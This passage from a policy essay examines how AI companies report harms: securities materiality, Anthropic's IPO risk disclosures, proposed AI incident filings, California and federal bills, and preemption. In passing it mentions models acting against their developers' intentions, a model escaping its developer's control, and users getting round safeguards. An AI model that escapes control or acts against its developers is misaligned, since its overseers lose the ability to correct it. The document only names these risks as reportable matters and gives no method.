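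A data centre that takes a tenth of a town's water in August may hardly affect its owner's profits, but the town council would want to know about it. The two kinds of materiality can also merge over time. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, cite the backlash against data centres as a case where public opinion and regulation can quickly threaten the business. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, so they are explaining the draft more than evaluating it.

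The draft includes Partnership on AI's own assessment of how much different readers use each kind of report. The table gives part of it.

| Report | Investors | Civil society and workers | Regulators | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings with the US securities regulator | Widely | Often | Widely | A little |
| System cards | Often | Often | Widely | Widely |
| Transparency reports on user data and content rules | A little | Widely | Often | Widely |
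| Incident reports | A little | A little | Widely | Widely |

Different readers need different information, which is a good reason not to put everything in one document. The rate of failed crisis referrals should be in a document that health officials will read, and a model's benchmark scores mean little to most investors.

The draft would have companies report on governance, strategy, how they manage risks and effects, and what they measure. Possible measurements include incidents, audit results, and the number and quality of jobs. But it imposes no new duties and doesn't specify how to calculate anything. A chatbot company could follow it and still report how many incidents occurred without saying how many users it has.

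It may have more force in the EU, where large companies covered by sustainability reporting law must describe their material effects on people. The EU's standards have no topic devoted to AI, but a covered company must add its own disclosures if it considers its AI's effects material and finds the existing topics inadequate. The company makes that judgement itself, although an auditor may question it. Partnership on AI reviewed the formal reports of 50 of the world's largest companies and concluded in *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever* that AI disclosures needed to be more consistent and comparable.

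### What investors have a right to know

US securities law already requires some of this information, but only for the benefit of people who buy shares. A company must describe its main risks in a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and again in its annual report on Form 10-K. It must also announce certain important events within four business days on Form 8-K.

The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) explains that a fact is legally material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For a possible event, courts weigh how likely it is against how large its effect would be.

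Suppose a chatbot's bad advice gives 500 users legal claims worth $200,000 each, and the company expects to lose half of them. The expected cost is $50 million. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), so that cost would equal about 0.3% of its revenue for those six months. The same cost would ruin a company that earned $40 million a year. The smaller company's investors would need to know about the claims, while Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably argue that its own investors did not.

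Securities law makes a given harm less likely to be reportable as the company grows, which is the opposite of what a public health official would want. The harm to users is the same whatever the company's size. The test isn't purely financial, since a lawsuit over a child's death could damage a company's reputation far more than its accounts. Most companies that have never sold shares to the public don't file securities reports.

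### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and few companies have described their risks at such length. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists risks ranging from losing key staff to cyberattacks and dangerous misinformation.

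Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got round them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). That would alert an investor to a danger, but a regulator would need to know how often people had got round the safeguards and whether anyone was hurt.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, argues that harms appear in Anthropic's IPO prospectus only as possible costs to the company. He says the prospectus mentions people relying too heavily on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

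Chakravorti has his own register of AI harms to promote, and some of his examples fit poorly. The prospectus understandably omits a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly accused people, because it was not Anthropic's product. But he is right about the purpose of the prospectus. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, and these reports would be a natural place for figures on ordinary harms. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort instead of results.

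The length of the risk section may be a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and called such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thought some parts still matter. He also thought the filing played down the danger from advanced AI, so a long list of risks may still understate the most serious one.

### A separate filing for AI incidents

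The Social Science Research Council proposes adding an AI incident item to the 8-K and a standing section on AI to the 10-K. It bases the proposal on a 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, which it believes has made companies report those incidents faster and in ways that are easier to compare. An AI incident could be a faulty model that misprices loans, or an error that forces a company to compensate customers.

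Existing filings contain little information of this kind. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Most announced deals or financial results. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together accounted for fewer than 1% of the filings.

Under the proposal, a sharp rise in harmful answers or in users' exposure to self-harm content could prompt a company to consider whether it had something to report. The public would learn of the rise only if the company decided that the effect on its business was material. Strauss and colleagues consider materiality a better test than technical thresholds such as computing power, because courts and investors already understand it. The proposal would be useful for sudden, expensive failures, but not for a steady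 rate of harm whose costs are immaterial to a large company.

Even this modest change lacks the regulator's support. When an advisory committee recommended AI disclosure guidelines in late 2025, Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, replied that investors could rely on the existing rules, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). He warned against writing detailed requirements for every new development.

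### The case for narrow laws

Anthropic made an early, detailed case for a narrow law in July 2025, when it proposed a transparency framework for only the largest developers. It suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Developers above either cut-off would publish their plans for managing the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic wanted light, flexible rules because AI testing methods can become outdated within months.

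The drafters of SB 53 had also learned from the failure of SB 1047, a more demanding bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 concentrated on transparency and became law. Its preamble acknowledges that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and leaves them to future legislation. *Trust but Verify* gives the reasoning behind such caution, which is that a government that acts too early may lock in policies that don't work.

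A narrow law is also clearer. A company knows its own revenue and can count the computing operations it used, but it has much more trouble deciding what counts as biased or bad advice, which even experts disagree about. Vague duties lead to defensive paperwork and to lawsuits such as xAI's.

Another objection to wider reporting is its cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that a patchwork of state AI laws hurts small companies most. The firm has an obvious interest because it invests in start-ups, but a fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a wider report took two employees at a total cost of $400,000 a year, that would be 0.08% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 20% for a start-up with $2 million. Social media companies have found their own reports expensive, and Bommasani and colleagues note the worry that the money comes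 out of safety work.

The most serious objection is that a large volume of reports could draw attention away from the most important ones. The hypothetical chatbot that contributes to 100 cases of serious self-harm a week would alone generate 5,200 incident reports a year. A report that a model had escaped its developer's control might go unread among them. The problem already exists with reports of child abuse material, many of which police can't act on. Partnership on AI similarly warns that unnecessary detail in company reports can hide important information.

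### How a wider law could answer

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because a law can exempt small companies from broad reporting duties as easily as from narrow ones. In their 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to choose thresholds that fit the law's purpose and to revise them over time. For ordinary harms, the natural measure is the number of users. The EU's strictest platform rules start at 45 million users, far more than a struggling start-up would have. A law can also phase in duties, as California's Adam's Law does by applying its audit requirements to smaller companies last.

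Reporting ordinary harms as yearly totals would mostly solve the problem of attention. The 5,200 cases would become one line in a table, next to the number of users. The table could go to a health department, while urgent warnings went to the emergency office. Officials could see that the rate had doubled without reading 5,200 reports.

People are also more likely to read short tables of standard figures than long descriptions of risk. In the first round of reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, X reported more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, and no more than two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages. Anyone could see the imbalance, and Dutch or Polish officials could ask X about it.

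The objection about clarity is harder to answer. No statute can make experts agree on what counts as a bad answer, so a wider law should start with things companies can count, such as users, banned accounts and results on a standard set of test conversations. It would miss some important harms, at least in its early years.

Supporters of narrow laws could fairly argue that legislators should deal with each ordinary harm in its own act, as California has done with companion chatbots and layoffs. Specialist agencies know their subjects, and if a court strikes down one act, the others remain in force. But this approach has the weakness Stein and colleagues identified, that the evidence stays in separate places. California's referral counts and child safety audits, for example, will be kept apart.

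Voluntary reporting has a poor record. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by the major platforms after that, and X stopped updating its transparency page. OpenAI also seems to have let its estimates of the number of users in distress go out of date. A narrow law does not stop this, because it lets companies decide whether to publish such figures.

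### Federal bills and the power to override states

Some federal bills would require reporting on more than catastrophic risk. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, would have required the Federal Trade Commission to write reporting rules for developers. Bommasani and colleagues matched its text to 20 of their 100 indicators, but only three of those covered how people use models and the effects of that use. The bill would have applied to any model with more than 30,000 monthly users, a threshold 1,500 times lower than the EU's and low enough to include many small companies. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

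The Hawley-Warner bill on AI and jobs goes furthest on labour in the current Congress, though it targets employers. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme to test the most advanced models. Its definition of an adverse incident includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets as well as loss of control. Officials would learn more about such damage, but testing is a poor way to gather regular statistics on everyday use.

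Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, partly determines what the states can require. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety.

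Such an exception would probably save Adam's Law. AB 2013 and SB 53 would be at much greater risk of preemption, and SB 243 would be a difficult case because its referral counts cover adults as well as children. If Congress set a minimum standard, states could still require more. If it required reports only on catastrophic risk and barred states from requiring others, it could cancel California's first crisis referral reports before operators file them in 2027.
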